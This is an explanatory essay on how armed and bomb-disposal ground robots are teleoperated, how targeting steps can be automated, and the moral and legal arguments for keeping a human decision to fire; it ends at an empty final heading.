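# Human-in-the-loop control of armed and bomb-disposal robots

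## How armed and bomb-disposal robots are controlled, and where a person can stand in the loop

An unmanned ground vehicle (UGV) is a land robot with no person aboard. The Soviet Union built radio-controlled tanks with machine guns in the 1930s, and from 1942 the German army used the Goliath, a small, cable-controlled tracked vehicle that carried 60 kg of explosive to its target. UGVs now haul supplies, clear mines and bring back the wounded. Bomb squads use them for explosive ordnance disposal (EOD), which means finding and examining bombs and other munitions and making them safe. Some UGVs carry machine guns. People control most disposal robots and most armed robots by teleoperation, which means sending continuous commands from a distance, guided by the robot's sensors.

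Software can now do parts of that person's job. Many of the people who build, use or criticise these robots are content to let software drive and search, but think a person should decide when a weapon fires, for moral, legal and technical reasons. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what the person at the controls does.

### The robot, its link and its control unit

Bomb-disposal and armed robots share most of their parts, and the Talon, a tracked robot from the US company Foster-Miller, has worked as both. Dean and Zecca (2006), in *Special Weapons Observation Remote reconnaissance Direct action System (SWORDS)*, counted about 500 Talons in Iraq and Afghanistan. The bare vehicle weighs 75 pounds (34 kg) and runs at about 5 miles an hour. For bomb disposal, it carries a jointed arm on top. The armed version, SWORDS, carries a motorised mount that can point a machine gun up to 30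 degrees to either side while the tracks stay still. The operator sees through cameras, with infrared lights for the dark.

Commands and pictures travel between the robot and its operator over a two-way radio or a fibre-optic cable, according to Army Technology's *TALON Tracked Military Robot*. The operator runs the robot from an operator control unit, which consists of a screen, controls and a radio. The Talon's unit has a four-part display. It is about the size of an attaché case, according to the maker's data sheet, *Weaponized Talon*. iRobot's PackBot, a rival to the Talon, sends its video to a rugged laptop. Users can add a seven-foot arm that carries four cameras, or a spool of fibre-optic cable for jobs where they would rather not depend on radio, iRobot's chief executive said in a 2006 GCN interview, *Colin Angle*.

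To point the gun slightly further left, the operator pushes a joystick. The control unit converts the push into a digital message and transmits it to a receiver on the robot. The receiver passes the message to an onboard computer, which runs the motor that turns the gun mount and the camera on it. The robot encodes the new picture and sends it back to the control unit. The operator does not know whether the gun has moved until the control unit displays that picture.

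Latency is the delay along this route. In Mobility Engineering's *Killer Robots*, Robert Testa, technical lead for remote weapons at the US Army's Picatinny Arsenal, said he aimed to keep video latency to at most 250 milliseconds, which is roughly when people start to notice it. He thought the problem was in some ways harder for a ground robot than for a large drone, because the drone launches one guided missile while the ground robot fires ten unguided bullets a second in cluttered surroundings.

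The link can also get worse. In the Army's tests of SWORDS, the video screen sometimes cut out and other radio signals interfered. Dean and Zecca list several changes that Army engineers asked for before soldiers received the robot. The control unit had to warn the gunner when communications degraded, and the gunner had to follow a set sequence to arm the weapon and then fire it. The engineers disabled firing on the move because the mount had no stabilisation. They also added a switch that let the operator power down a robot that had gone beyond its useful range, which was 400 to 800 metres with a clear line of sight and 100 to 200 metres without one.

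### Eight steps, each of which software can take over

Firing a weapon at someone is the end of a longer job. For a ground robot it helps to split that job into eight steps:

- Move: bring the robot to a place from which it can observe or shoot.
- Search: sweep the cameras over the scene.
- Detect: notice that something is there.
- Identify: work out what or who it is.
- Decide: choose whether to attack this target, now.
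- Aim: point the weapon and keep it on the target.
- Fire: release the shot.
- Assess: check what the shot did and whether the job is over.

Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, give a similar list of tasks, from acquiring and tracking a target through to detonation. They conclude that calling a machine "autonomous" is meaningless without saying which task it performs alone. Once set, a toaster and a landmine both work without a person, using very simple switches, but people worry about the mine because of the task it performs.

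Ground robots have lately gained the most obvious independence in movement. In 2026 a regiment of Ukraine's National Guard reported that one of its robots had driven nearly 20 kilometres on a combat mission with no operator steering it. UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission* reports that soldiers first scanned the route with a laser and built a three-dimensional model of it, and that the robot then used cameras and sensors to recognise terrain and obstacles. The soldiers valued not having to steer partly because it left operators free to watch for mines and enemy drones, as UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* also reported.

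Searching and detecting come next. The Ukrainian company DevDroid fits its armed ground robots with a day camera that can pick out soldiers at up to 1,000 metres, a wide-angle camera for the ground ahead, and a thermal camera that can detect a person at 600 to 700 metres, depending on the weather. In one mode, the software alerts the operator when anything in the picture moves, and in another only when it finds people. These are the manufacturer's claims, made by its director and reported in Delo.ua's *Українська DevDroid інтегрувала ШІ-систему виявлення цілей у наземні роботизовані комплекси*.

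Software that identifies targets and aims weapons is also on order or on sale. The Pentagon is seeking a system that can tell a small drone from a bird faster than a human operator can, according to Military Times' *Pentagon turns to AI targeting to help troops shoot drones* (2026). The first version is for the Common Remotely Operated Weapon Station (CROWS), a gun mount that troops already operate with a screen and joystick from inside their vehicles. "Man-sized targets" are a secondary aim of the project, and the Pentagon will disqualify any bidder who leaves out the human in the loop. The Bullfrog, a machine-gun mount that the US Marine Corps chose in 2026, has software that finds, identifies and tracks a target and aims the gun at it, but an operator has to approve the shot, according to TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people* (2026).

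The remaining step is the decision to fire, and no great technical barrier prevents automating it. Testa told Mobility Engineering in the 2010s that his engineers could "easily enable" the remote weapons of the day to aim and engage by themselves. They held back because of doctrine, and because the sensors and processors of the time gave little or no assurance about what the gun would be shooting at. Sensors have improved since, but the order of difficulty he described is still useful: knowing what the gun is shooting at is harder than making it fire by itself.

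Weapons delivery is the step at which a weapon is released or fired at a chosen target, and autonomy there is independent of autonomy in movement. A robot can drive itself 20 kilometres with its gun locked until a person acts, while a landmine detonates without anyone's approval even though it cannot move. SIPRI's *Mapping the development of autonomy in weapon systems* (2017) treats autonomy for mobility and autonomy for targeting under separate headings. The separation is imperfect in practice, because software that finds, labels and frames a target partly shapes what the operator sees when she makes her decision. Still, a robot can be made more autonomous without letting it decide to kill, and one can accept the first without the second.

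### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on weapons classify control arrangements by the person's role in deciding to fire and in firing. *Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012) defines three categories in wording that is often cited, and Scharre and Horowitz use nearly the same three.

With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot fire at a target until a person takes a positive action to authorise it. Much of what follows can still be automated. The German Wren torpedo of the Second World War ran straight for 400 metres and then steered itself towards the noise of a ship's propeller, using two underwater microphones. It still counts as in the loop, because a submarine crew had chosen that ship and launched the torpedo at it. This kind of steering is called terminal guidance, in which a weapon guides itself over the last part of its path to a target that a person has already chosen.

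With a human on the loop, the weapon can select and attack targets by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The US Patriot air-defence system has such a mode. Once a crew switches it on, the system engages incoming missiles or aircraft that fit its settings unless somebody intervenes. Scharre and Horowitz found in 2015 that at least 30 countries had or were developing defences like this, for attacks too fast for a person to approve each shot. All the established examples targeted objects such as rockets and aircraft, and their crews sat close by.

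When a human is out of the loop, the weapon selects and attacks targets without human input once activated. Israel's Harpy is the standard example. Its operator launches it towards an area where enemy radars are likely to be, without knowing which radar it will attack. The Harpy circles and, when it detects a radar that meets its criteria, dives into it.

There are newer cases, but most involve aircraft and some are not well established. Amir (2026) reported that a Swedish drone picked and struck its own target with the help of a map that people had drawn. Small Wars Journal (2026) discusses a contested report of a Ukrainian test with nobody in the loop. However, The Decoder summarised a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which found in the spring of 2026 that people were still making all the attack decisions in Ukraine.

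The three labels are useful but simplified, as DiNapoli (2026) notes in *The End of the Loop*. A weapon can move between categories. Patriot, for example, also has a mode in which a person approves every engagement, and its crew can switch modes by changing a setting. Scharre's *Autonomy, "Killer Robots," and Human Control in the Use of Force* gives a subtler case, a US bomb that scatters small heat-seeking charges over a group of vehicles. A pilot who has seen the vehicles and decided to attack them is in the loop, but if the pilot dropped the same bomb blindly over a wood, the bomb would be selecting its own targets.

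An "autonomous weapon system" is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action, so the term covers both on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop weapons. But Human Rights Watch counts an on-the-loop weapon as "fully autonomous" only if the supervision is so limited that the person might as well be absent.

### A figure at a doorway

Among other jobs, Dean and Zecca proposed using SWORDS to clear ground-floor rooms, with the operator several hundred metres away. In an imaginary example of that job, a tracked robot with a machine gun rolls down a passage towards an open door, and a figure steps into the doorway holding something long.

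SWORDS worked with a human in the loop and almost no automation, so the gun did not fire unless the operator fired it. With this kind of control, the operator drives the robot there (move), pans the camera along the passage (search), notices the figure (detect) and stops the robot. From a small video picture, she has to work out whether the figure is holding a rifle or a broom, and whether the person is attacking, surrendering or doing something harmless (identify). She may have other information, such as a radio message that a family lives there. She decides whether to shoot (decide). If she does, she lays the aiming mark on the figure (aim), goes through the arming sequence and presses the trigger (fire), then checks the result on the screen (assess).

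With added software, the robot drives itself down the passage, finds the figure, draws a box around it, labels it "armed person" and turns the gun. The operator then sees a prompt on her screen to approve the shot. The machine may now handle six of the eight steps, but the rule is still that it does not fire without her approval. She used to spend a minute driving and looking, and now she only judges a label. How well people make such judgements has to be tested by experiment.

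When the operator is on the loop, the software does the same work up to the label, but then fires unless she stops it. If the system shows a countdown, she can veto the shot. If it doesn't, she may not learn of a mistake until the gun fires. If her picture is a quarter of a second old, she needs one second to react, and the gun fires ten rounds a second, about a dozen rounds will have left the barrel before her stop command leaves the control unit. The command can end the burst, but the figure in the doorway may already have been hit.

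With nobody in the loop, a person chooses the building, the hours and a description of what to shoot at, then switches the robot on. When the software matches a figure to that description, the gun fires without anyone having decided to shoot that particular person. The Harpy's operator likewise doesn't decide to attack a particular radar, but a sensor can recognise a radar by the signal it transmits. A sensor has much less information for identifying a person with a long object in a dim passage.

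The arrangements also differ when the radio link fails. An in-the-loop gun cannot fire, because no approval can reach it. Designers of an on-the-loop gun must choose whether it keeps operating, which puts it out of the loop until the link returns, or stops, which lets an enemy disable it by jamming the link. An out-of-the-loop gun keeps operating, which is a large part of its appeal to an army whose radios the enemy is jamming.

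### Why bomb-disposal robots belong in the same discussion

A bomb-disposal operator uses the same kind of screen and link, and goes through much the same steps. In the procedure iRobot's Colin Angle described to GCN, the PackBot drives up to a suspected bomb and sends back video and sound. The operator uses the robot's arm to dig around the device and find out what it is. The robot can pull out any wires. If the team understands the device well enough, they can destroy its detonation system by firing a burst of water through the device.

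That last act, firing the disrupter, is the disposal operator's equivalent of pulling a trigger. The shot is meant to break the bomb's circuit before it can work, but if misjudged it may set the bomb off, or destroy a harmless bag and any evidence inside it. Because the target is an object, most of the moral argument about killing by machine does not apply. There is still the practical question of how well someone can judge an irreversible act through a camera. Bomb squads have been dealing with that question for far longer than the crews of armed robots have.

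Armed and bomb-disposal robots also share hardware. Army Technology lists optional fittings for the Talon that include mounts for an X-ray unit, two kinds of disrupter and a shotgun, as well as a wire cutter and a pair of isolated firing circuits. Army slides from 2005, in the archive of the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA), trace the armed version to a "boot strap project" by a bomb-disposal sergeant, who took an existing disposal Talon, reinforced its arm and tried it with a grenade launcher and a rocket launcher. The purpose-built gun mount came later. Gilmore (2006) reports in *Army's Veteran Bomb-Disposal Robot Now 'Packs Heat'* that when the Army exhibited the armed robot at the Washington Auto Show in January 2006, the soldier who explained it to the press was also a bomb-disposal sergeant, back from Iraq.

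## The moral and legal arguments for a human decision to fire

iRobot, the maker of the PackBot, sold thousands of robots to armies while its executives said that none of them would ever decide to kill. They wanted far more autonomy in driving and none in firing. The moral and legal case for that position is older and wider than one company, but iRobot's version is a good place to begin because it ties the ethics to what an operator actually does.

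### A robot that drives itself and a person who shoots

Joseph Dyer, iRobot's chief operating officer and once the US Navy's chief test pilot, compared robots to old fighter aircraft. When he began flying, he said in Second Line of Defense's *Vice Admiral Joseph W. Dyer, U.S. Navy (Ret.) on the Future of Military Robotics* (2010), the airframe, engine and navigation took up 80 percent of a pilot's time, leaving 20 percent for the mission. Modern fighters had almost reversed those shares, but robot operators still spent most of their time controlling the machine. An operator might have to steer for half a mile before starting work on a bomb. iRobot first added two simple remedies, a "cruise control" that kept the robot on its heading until the operator changed it, and a routine that sent the robot back along its own path if it lost the radio link, so that nobody had to walk out and fetch it.

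Dyer told Scientific American in *Are Military Bots the Best Way to Clear Improvised Explosive Devices?* that there would always be a person in the loop where lethality was concerned. He did not think it ethically right to hand life-and-death decisions to a machine, "even if it's a very capable system". If he meant that literally, better sensors would not remove his objection.

Dyer wrote in *Robots on the battlefield* that smart weapons hit what they aim at but leave out "the up-close and personal understanding of what's on the other end". A ground robot with cameras and a microphone can give some of that understanding to the person who has to decide whether to fire.

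Gizmodo's *iRobot CEO Talks Past, Present and Future of Robotics* paraphrases Colin Angle, iRobot's chief executive, as saying that an operator who clears a building with a robot is not worried about his own life and so can use non-lethal force. Angle called this "shoot second". A soldier who meets someone holding a long object in a doorway has perhaps a second to judge what it is, and if he waits and it is a rifle, he may die. An operator several hundred metres away risks losing a robot by waiting, but can look again, call out through the robot's speaker, and even let the person fire first.

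This is a strong argument for remote control, but it depends on conditions that Angle did not state. Nobody on the operator's side can be near the robot, no hostage can be in the room, and her commanders must be willing to lose the machine. She must also learn something new by waiting, and if the picture is dim and blurred, she may see no more after five seconds than she did at first.

Dyer's promise has a weak point. In his essay, he describes how aircraft gained stability aids, then autopilots, then automatic landings and take-offs, until people realised that an aircraft could fly with nobody aboard. He expected ground robots to develop in the same small steps, and he expected iRobot to build armed ones when its military customers needed them. He gives no technical reason why this development would stop before robots decide when to fire. He also told Second Line of Defense that operators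 would move from driving one robot to supervising several. If an army uses the time saved on driving to give each operator three robots, she will have no more time than before to assess the figure in the doorway.

Angle's prediction was more guarded than Dyer's. The notes of an on-stage interview, Strategic News Service's *Integrating Robots into Our Homes, Healthcare, and Beyond*, record him as saying that robots should not make life-or-death decisions and that people would not leave the loop, "at least not in my lifetime". The notes also include an academic view that a robot's misfire would finish the industry, and the soldiers' view that misfires happen every day and they would still rather have the robot. A company that might face that outcome has a commercial reason to promise that a human will decide when to fire. The promise may still be right, but it needs better support than the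 seller's word.

### Whether the law of war needs a person's judgement

Three rules of the law of war apply to a decision to fire. Distinction requires attackers to aim at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do what is feasible to spare civilians, for example by waiting to fire.

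The legal argument is that the laws of war require judgement in context and machines cannot exercise it, so no weapon should choose human targets by itself. For example, someone has to decide whether a person is fighting or surrendering, and whether a child behind him makes the shot excessive. The roboticist Sharkey (2019) described the machines' limits bluntly, writing of life-and-death decisions going to machines "not bright enough to be called stupid".

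DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer who supports human control, nevertheless calls the prediction that AI cannot apply distinction and proportionality "specious". He argues that much of the work consists of weighing data within limits that people have set, and that software already does comparable work when it suggests a medical diagnosis. Software also never gets tired, hungry or bored. He adds that if people were there only to secure compliance with existing law, no new rule about human control would be needed, because a weapon that couldn't comply would already be illegal.

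A strong argument for leaving the decision to a human is that judging a person's intentions is harder than detecting an object. Schraagen's *Bounded Autonomy* gives an example from driving. A driver with the right of way sees a cyclist coming fast from the left and avoiding eye contact, so he waits. If the cyclist looks up and slows down, the driver goes ahead or waves him through. A camera can detect the cyclist in both cases, but the driver is judging what the cyclist intends to do. Schraagen also quotes Jon Lindsay's remark that AI depends on plentiful data and stable collective judgements, and that war destroys both. People in a war zone have good reason to behave in ways that nobody recorded in peacetime.

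Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, gave direct evidence for this reply in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). She described image-recognition software that correctly identified a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire engine in their normal positions but misidentified them when they lay at odd angles. A bus is far more likely to be on its side on a battlefield than on a road. Image recognition has improved a great deal since 2019, so her examples don't establish how a current system would classify a figure in a passage, but they do show that a test would have to include objects in unusual positions.

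Peter Asaro, a philosopher who co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, makes a version of the legal argument that does not depend on how capable machines are. In a 2012 article that DiNapoli quotes at length, Asaro points out that the law of war gives combatants a duty to deliberate about the possible loss of life and openly appeals to their compassion, but provides no formula for weighing lives against military advantage. A machine might reach the same answer as a conscientious officer without anyone having fulfilled that duty. Kathleen Lawand of the International Committee of the Red Cross made a similar point in 2018, saying that it is humans who apply the law and must respect it.

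But a commander who sends an autonomous robot into a building has also deliberated, though earlier and about a kind of target rather than a particular person. The law already accepts some deliberation in advance. An artillery officer, for example, does not weigh each shell separately. The objection to autonomous weapons depends on how far ahead someone can deliberate before the facts change. That time will be very different for a warship on the open sea and for a passage in a house where a family may be living. Asaro's argument is therefore strongest in the places where ground robots are meant to work, but it does not rule out autonomous weapons everywhere.

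### Whether anyone could fairly take the blame

The best-known moral argument against autonomous weapons concerns blame. Sparrow (2007), a philosopher, asks who would answer for it if such a weapon did something that we would call a war crime had a soldier done it. His argument runs as follows:

1. People can fight a war justly only if there is someone whom we can justly hold responsible for the deaths in it.
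2. The candidates for deaths caused by an autonomous weapon are the people who designed it, the officer who ordered its use and the machine itself, and it would not be just to hold any of them responsible.
3. So it is unethical to use autonomous weapons in war.

Nearly all the dispute is about step 2. The designers set out to build a machine that makes its own choices, so its choices are not simply theirs. The officer chose the mission but did not choose the killing, and perhaps could not foresee it. Blaming the machine achieves nothing because it cannot suffer a punishment or feel guilt. Other writers call the result a "responsibility gap". The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls the version about punishment the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

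The obvious objection, made by Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) in *Meaningful Human Command*, is that responsibility never disappears, because a hierarchy of control and a chain of human decisions lead up to every deployment. DiNapoli shows how an inquiry might follow such a chain. In the example, a commander orders a drone to attack a man aged thirty to forty in a blue hat within a small map square, and the drone kills a civilian. If several men there fitted the description, the fault lies mainly with the people who wrote it. If the drone mistook a yellow hat for a blue one, the designers and testers may be at fault. If it could never tell blue from yellow and nobody had told the commander, the people who trained the operators may be to blame.

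Sparrow can reply that these are cases of a faulty tool, and that he has in mind a machine that acts on its own reasons. But *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, an article in the same journal, contends that this idea is incoherent, and I can see why. If the machine makes decisions as people do, it begins to look like something we could blame. If it doesn't, its "decision" is the working of a device that people built and switched on, and we can judge them for carelessness in the usual way. I don't expect a gun mount with a person detector to raise Sparrow's problem.

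Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, accept that someone must be responsible. They suggest that a person of high enough standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for what the robots do. A general who signed would have a good reason to have the robots tested properly. But this doesn't quite meet Sparrow's first premise, which requires someone who deserves the blame, because a person who volunteers to take the blame may not deserve it.

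Even if there is no gap in theory, the wrong person can get the blame in practice. In 2017 the US destroyer John S. McCain collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. As DiNapoli recounts, the Navy first blamed the crew and charged the captain with homicide. Investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. No one who developed or installed the system is known to have faced consequences. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", in which the human operator takes the blame for a failure of the whole system.

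Having a human in the loop does not by itself ensure accountability, which is a problem for anyone who wants one mainly for that reason. A court could try the operator who pressed "approve" beside a box labelled "armed person", but whether she is the right person to try depends on what she could see, how long she had to decide, and what anyone had told her about the software's mistakes.

### Whether a machine's decision to kill wrongs the victim

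Some people would object to a machine deciding to kill even if it picked only lawful targets and a general had accepted responsibility for it. Asaro considers it a critical question whether machines should make life-and-death decisions at all, and Christof Heyns raised the same concern at the United Nations in 2013. On this view, whoever decides to kill a person must at least recognise him as a person and treat his death as a serious matter, or the killing wrongs him. Software that matches a shape to a description can do neither, so its decision to kill wrongs even an enemy fighter whom a soldier could lawfully have shot.

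DiNapoli rejects the argument about legal competence. He argues instead that people must be involved on one side of a war so that they can recognise the humanity of the other. He imagines an autonomous drone following a group of fighters along a city street. They turn into a quieter road, where some civilians are still close by, and the drone fires. The civilian deaths are not excessive by the legal standard, but he thinks a person might have waited until the fighters were one block further on, where there would have been no civilians.

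That example is weaker than it looks, because the fault may lie in the drone's instructions rather than the absence of a human. A programmer could tell the drone to wait whenever waiting is likely to save civilians and the target is not about to escape. DiNapoli might answer that nobody can write down every occasion for mercy in advance. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* attributes a more general version of that answer to the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser, who hold that no one can turn moral reasoning into a set of rules and that a machine cannot act for the right reasons even when it does the right thing.

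The more serious objection to the dignity argument is that people at war have long killed others they never saw, with shells, mines and bombs dropped at night. A man killed by shellfire gets no more recognition from the gunner than he would from a robot. If such deaths don't violate dignity, it is hard to say why a robot's shot does, and if they do, much of modern warfare violates dignity too. Also, if the robot is only a means that a commander uses, the commander is the one who shows respect for the enemy or fails to.

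A defender of the human decision to fire can say that the gunner's side at least chose to attack that position, while the robot's side never chose this man. She can add that a low standard in artillery is no reason to lower it further. I find the second point better, since a gunner may know very little about who is in the position. *Robots and respect* (Sparrow, 2016) returned to the subject and took seriously the ethical case for allowing autonomous targeting in at least some circumstances.

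Distance also weakens the dignity argument. DiNapoli supports the argument with Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which people gave what they believed were electric shocks on an experimenter's orders, and with the psychologist Roger Brown's comparison between dropping bombs from 10,000 feet and attacking someone close up. The further away the victim is, the easier it is to forget that he is a person. But the operator of an armed robot is also distant from her victim, whom she sees on a small screen while in no danger herself. Her robot may be only a few metres from him, which gives her a closer view than a bomber crew has, and this was Dyer's point about understanding what is on the other end. Anyone who defends a human trigger on grounds of dignity therefore has reason to care about the quality of the operator's picture as well as her power to veto a shot.

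### Whether anyone can predict what the weapon will do

The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, puts more weight on prediction. It reasons that people who use a weapon must be able to limit its effects, and that they can limit only what they can roughly foresee. People who switch on an autonomous weapon do not know exactly what it will attack, or when or where, so they need safeguards to make up for that ignorance. In 2017, according to DiNapoli, the Red Cross asked for predictable weapons, human supervision with the ability to intervene, and enough information for the operator. It also asked for limits on a weapon's tasks, target types, surroundings, running time and range of movement.

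One counterargument is that soldiers are unpredictable too. An army deals with this by training them and watching how they perform, and it could do the same with software. DiNapoli points out that Johannes Kepler used observations to work out how the planets move more than fifty years before Isaac Newton explained why. In the same way, testers might learn how a weapon behaves without being able to follow its internal workings.

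Test results for a military robot will go out of date, however, because enemies change their behaviour. Once soldiers learn what the software detects, they will hide it or imitate it. Hepworth and colleagues list a thinking adversary among the things that set military robots apart from civilian ones. Cummings, who favours testing in principle, wrote in 2019 that engineers did not know how to predict when an image-recognition system would make a mistake. If five hundred robots run the same software, an enemy who finds a way to fool it can fool all of them, whereas a human sentry who is easy to fool is only one weak point.

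The prediction argument supports tight limits on autonomous weapons. Schraagen describes the Phalanx and Goalkeeper guns, developed in the 1970s to defend warships against incoming missiles, which use no AI. Operators set the speeds and angles of approach that count as a threat, switch the gun on as a last resort and watch it. The gun will shoot down a friendly object that fits the settings, but it fires at objects, in a small space and for a short time. The Red Cross acknowledged in 2021 that autonomous weapons were already in use for specific tasks in narrow circumstances. A robot that roams a town looking for armed people would lack nearly all the limits that make the ship's gun tolerable.

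### The case for a machine without fear

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, thinks this debate should judge machines by whether they behave better than soldiers, above all by committing fewer war crimes, rather than by whether they always act rightly. Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) adopt his position in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a study for the US Office of Naval Research, and remark that this standard looks low given how often soldiers break the rules.

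Lin and colleagues give several reasons why a robot might meet that standard. Fear, adrenaline and stress make soldiers overreact, and grief leads some to take revenge on prisoners or civilians. A robot has none of these reactions and does not get tired. It could also record what nearby soldiers do and report any abuses to headquarters, which might make soldiers less likely to commit them. Engineers could program it to follow the law of war and its orders about when to fire, without first resolving broader ethical questions. Lin and colleagues concede that this may be harder than it sounds. If it can be done, requiring a person to decide when to fire would mean accepting civilian deaths that a machine would have avoided, which is a difficulty for Dyer and Angle.

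The "shoot second" argument also supports Arkin's case. Angle said that the operator can wait because she isn't in danger. Danger doesn't matter to the robot either, and Dyer himself told Second Line of Defense that one of the beautiful things about robots is that they are "fearless". If safety makes patience possible, a program can hold its fire as long as any operator can, without getting angry or bored. An army could even program the robot never to fire first, an order no commander could decently give a soldier on foot.

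The reply to Arkin is that fear explains only some wrongful killings. A robot that mistakes a broom for a rifle will still shoot the person holding it, even though it feels no fear. Waiting helps only if the robot can use what it observes in the meantime, so Schraagen's point about intentions applies here too. A robot without fear or hatred may also lack pity. Emotion can prevent a killing, as when a soldier notices that a person is shaking and lowers his weapon.

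I think the most important difficulty is that Arkin compares the robot with a frightened soldier on the spot. Where an army already has a remotely controlled robot, the relevant comparison is with an operator in safety, perhaps with software to help her find the target. Remote control has already removed her fear for her own life, so autonomy adds no advantage there. Other human weaknesses remain. Cummings points out that bias, time pressure and too much information affect drone operators too, and a remote operator can still be tired or want revenge. Experiments are needed to find out how large the machine's remaining advantage is and whether its extra mistakes would cancel it, because neither Arkin's argument nor Angle's settles these questions.

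### Control, certification or command

Most critics of autonomous weapons want "meaningful human control", the disputed standard that a person must understand a particular use of force and be able to direct or stop it. The phrase entered the international debate in 2014, and governments have still not agreed on what it means. It addresses a weakness in the phrase "human in the loop", which sets no standard for the human's decision and so covers a person who presses "fire" every time a light comes on. Experiments have tested how readily people come to act this way.

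Asaro's organisation proposed that meaningful human control requires the commander or operator to be fully aware of the target area, take an active part in the attack, have enough time to think about the target and the likely harm to others, and be able to call off the attack quickly. DiNapoli finds this definition too strict and says control is generally meaningful "if a human maintains the ability to understand and shape its outcomes".

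He argues that people can do that while designing and testing a weapon, while operating it, or while supervising it, and that less control at one stage requires more at another. He gives the example of a father in a park with two four-year-olds, who trusts his own daughter to stop at the road because he has spent years teaching her, but takes the neighbour's child by the hand. He says the US Army's C-RAM gun, which shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, can likewise be under meaningful human control even in its fully automatic mode, because engineers decided beforehand what counts as a threat.

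That is reasonable for a gun that shoots at rockets, but it fits badly with DiNapoli's reason for involving people, which was that they should recognise the humanity of the enemy. An engineer who tested the software two years ago has not recognised the humanity of the man in the doorway. Yet DiNapoli's blue-hat example suggests that he would still let a machine pick out a person from a description. His standard can assign responsibility well and keep a weapon predictable while leaving the dignity argument unanswered.

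Cummings would replace human control at the moment of firing with certification. She doubts that pilots or operators under time pressure ever had much control. In 1994 two American fighter pilots over Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard, and one inquiry counted 130 human errors. When the target is fixed, such as a building, planners have days or weeks to study it, and a Tomahawk cruise missile finds it more accurately than a pilot would. She argues in Technology and Society that the meaningful human decision is the earlier one to approve the target.

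Under her proposal, a senior person would certify that the target is legitimate and state the conditions. The makers and the armed forces would then have to prove, in rigorous tests, that the weapon identifies such targets and reacts to surprises better than people do in similar circumstances. She would also end US arms manufacturers' legal protection against claims for battlefield accidents. She thinks commanders would be obliged to use a weapon that passed. But she was firm that no weapon available in 2019 could pass these tests for moving or unexpected targets, and that a person still had to choose them.

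Certification has the advantage of requiring evidence, but one of Cummings's own examples shows where it can fail. In 1999 an American bomb hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The bomb hit the building it was aimed at, but officials working from faulty maps had approved the wrong one. Cummings acknowledges the mistake and says that at least the line of accountability was clear. It is also unclear who could stage a realistic test of a robot in a house full of strangers, with an enemy trying to deceive it.

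Hepworth and colleagues propose a third standard, "meaningful human command". They borrow it from mission command, in which an officer tells subordinates what to achieve and why, sets limits, and leaves the method to them. They argue that close control wastes the speed of an autonomous machine and depends on a radio link that the enemy will attack. The commander should therefore, in their view, give the machine an aim, some limits and a list of situations in which it must report back.

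Their worked example is imaginary and involves no weapon. A robot has to carry an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. It offers the commander three routes, and he chooses the one with moderate cover. He tells it to put concealment before speed and to contact him if a change of route would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 percent. The robot messages the commander, but the message fails to get through. It takes the detour anyway, because the commander's overall aim was to save the soldier, and he approves the decision when he learns of it.

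This approach is sensible for a robot ambulance, but it does not carry over to firing a gun. When the link failed and the robot went past its limit, the commander could approve this afterwards because nothing irreversible had happened. Approving a mistaken shot afterwards would be useless. A careful commander could forbid the robot to fire without permission, but that would put a human in the loop for that step. Hepworth and colleagues also accept that machines cannot take part in mutual trust, which is part of what makes mission command work between people.

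The rival standards come apart when one asks what they require before a robot shoots the figure in the doorway.

| Standard | What a person must do | Must a person approve this shot? |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop, as Dyer understands it | Make every life-and-death decision | Yes |
| Meaningful human control, strict version (Asaro's organisation) | Know the scene, take part in the attack, have time to think and be able to stop it | Yes, and with time to think |
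| Meaningful human control, as DiNapoli defines it | Understand and shape the weapon's behaviour by testing, operating or supervising it | Not always |
| Meaningful human certification, in Technology and Society | Approve the target and conditions, and prove that the weapon identifies targets better than people | No, if the weapon has passed |
| Meaningful human command, as Hepworth and colleagues describe it | Set the aim, the limits and the occasions for reporting back | No, if the commander has delegated the decision |

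### What would be left if the machines were better

One way to sort these arguments is to imagine that the technical problems have been solved. Suppose that a thousand unarmed people each step into a doorway. The best remote operators, with good pictures and enough time, would wrongly shoot ten of them, and a certified machine would wrongly shoot four. These numbers are invented, and no one has run such a test.

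Sharkey's complaint that the machines are stupid no longer applies, and the rules on distinction and precaution seem to support using the machine. The prediction argument is much weaker but still has some force. If the four deaths were unrelated accidents, there should be a similar number in the next thousand doorways, but there might be forty if they all came from one flaw that an enemy could exploit.

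Sparrow's argument still applies as machines improve. It may even get stronger, because a more capable machine makes more choices that nobody else made for it. But if his critics are right that people remain answerable for the devices they deploy, that is true however well the devices work.

The dignity argument also still stands, as does Dyer's flat statement that the decision should never belong to a machine. But following either now means six more deaths in every thousand. Someone who holds that the rule has no exceptions must be prepared to accept those deaths and to explain to the six families why a human error was better. A more moderate defender can treat dignity as a weighty reason that saving enough lives would override. That position seems more plausible to me, but it is no longer a prohibition in principle.

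The dignity argument does not apply to bomb disposal, where the target is an object. If a machine could judge better than a technician when to fire the disrupter at a suspicious bag, there would be little moral reason to require her approval, apart from the need to know who is responsible for a mistake. Someone who would let a machine decide when to fire the disrupter, but not when to fire a gun at a person, is therefore relying on a reason other than accuracy.

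### Making war easier

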